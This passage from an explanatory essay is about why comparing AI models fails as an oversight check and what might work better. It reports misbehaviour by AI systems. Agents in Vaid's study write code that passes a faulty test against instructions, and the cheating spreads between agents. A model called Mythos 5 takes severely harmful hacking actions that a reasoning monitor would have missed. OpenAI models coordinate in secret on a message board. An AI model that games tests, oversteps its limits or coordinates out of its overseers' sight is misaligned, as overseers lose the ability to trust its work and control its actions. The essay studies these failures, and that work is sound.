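Comparison became more useful once Anthropic knew what to test. Its pre-release checks had given no warning, partly because they had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. In a new test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time, so outlier detection would now catch Mythos 5 but pass the other two.

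Anthropic also found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to treat the internet as a simulation.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also come to fail together by copying one another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, and preregistered the predictions and analysis.

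Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Further experiments traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the tests. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

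These figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments. The effect varied between models:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But that ranking may depend on the task. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

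Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not always last, however, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

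The agents seem to have imitated one another rather than colluded. The German car makers each held back on the understanding that the others would too, but Vaid's agents made no such agreement. When the cheater recommended its method in a team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. Showing lone agents an unattributed working cheat raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to a teammate made no further difference. Agents seem to have found in the record a method that worked and a sign that the system allowed it.

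OpenAI's Hugging Face case came closer to coordination. According to Osmonbekov, before the breach OpenAI's models had, without the company's knowledge, used an internal message board to help one another with tasks. Anthropic found no coordination in its own incidents, where the models worked alone.

Imitation and collusion need different remedies. Immunity can persuade a member of a cartel to confess, but agents that merely copy one another have no agreement to reveal. In Vaid's experiments, warnings reduced cheating. When one teammate had cheated and the record did not show whether the system had accepted the code, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But the warnings had to come before the system accepted the cheat. After that, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

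An overseer who compares the agents has the same problem in both cases. If five agents each have an independent 94% chance of cheating, all five cheat about 73% of the time. Most of the rest of the time, the odd one out is the only honest agent.

### Finding an independent check

An overseer can look for comparison models that make different mistakes. The overseer has to measure how similar the models are, because Kim and colleagues found that choosing models from different companies is not enough. This requires each model's answers to individual questions, which Goel and colleagues urge developers to publish alongside total scores. They also found some evidence that variety helps. When they trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, the stronger model gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. But they found only a correlation and could not show that the difference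 caused the gain.

Even one model that differs from the rest can reveal a failure they share, if the overseer doesn't simply go by the majority. Suppose the trick in the five-model example doesn't work on one of the models. On most of the 5,000 requests where the others fail, that model would be the only one to refuse, and a majority vote would count its refusal as the mistake. Some safety systems instead treat any serious disagreement as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled parts of the wings on the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

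Fixed reference tests don't require a good comparator. Knight and Leveson could count shared failures only because they had the gold program. Earlier researchers who assumed that two programs were right whenever they agreed could not have found those failures. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues recommend checking AI judges against known right answers, separately for each judge and each model. But a fixed test can be wrong, like Vaid's faulty test, and it catches only the failures its designers thought to check for. Vaid proposes accepting code only if it also passes hidden tests, but did not try this.

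Public rules could make some checks compulsory, whatever competitors do. In August 2026 a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) criticised the whole industry's testing norms and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose incidents. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not monitored their tests in real time. An inspector could check each company for such monitoring without ranking the companies.

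The overseer can also compare models with people. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that AI models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do. People might therefore notice some things that every model misses. In its July account, Anthropic suggested that a human in Mythos 5's place would probably have realised that the exercise had become real, but it based this on judgement, not on an experiment with people. A company could test it by giving professional security testers a safe copy of the same exercise and counting how many stop. Even if the testers agreed, they could all be wrong, because people can also make the same mistakes as one another, as some programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.
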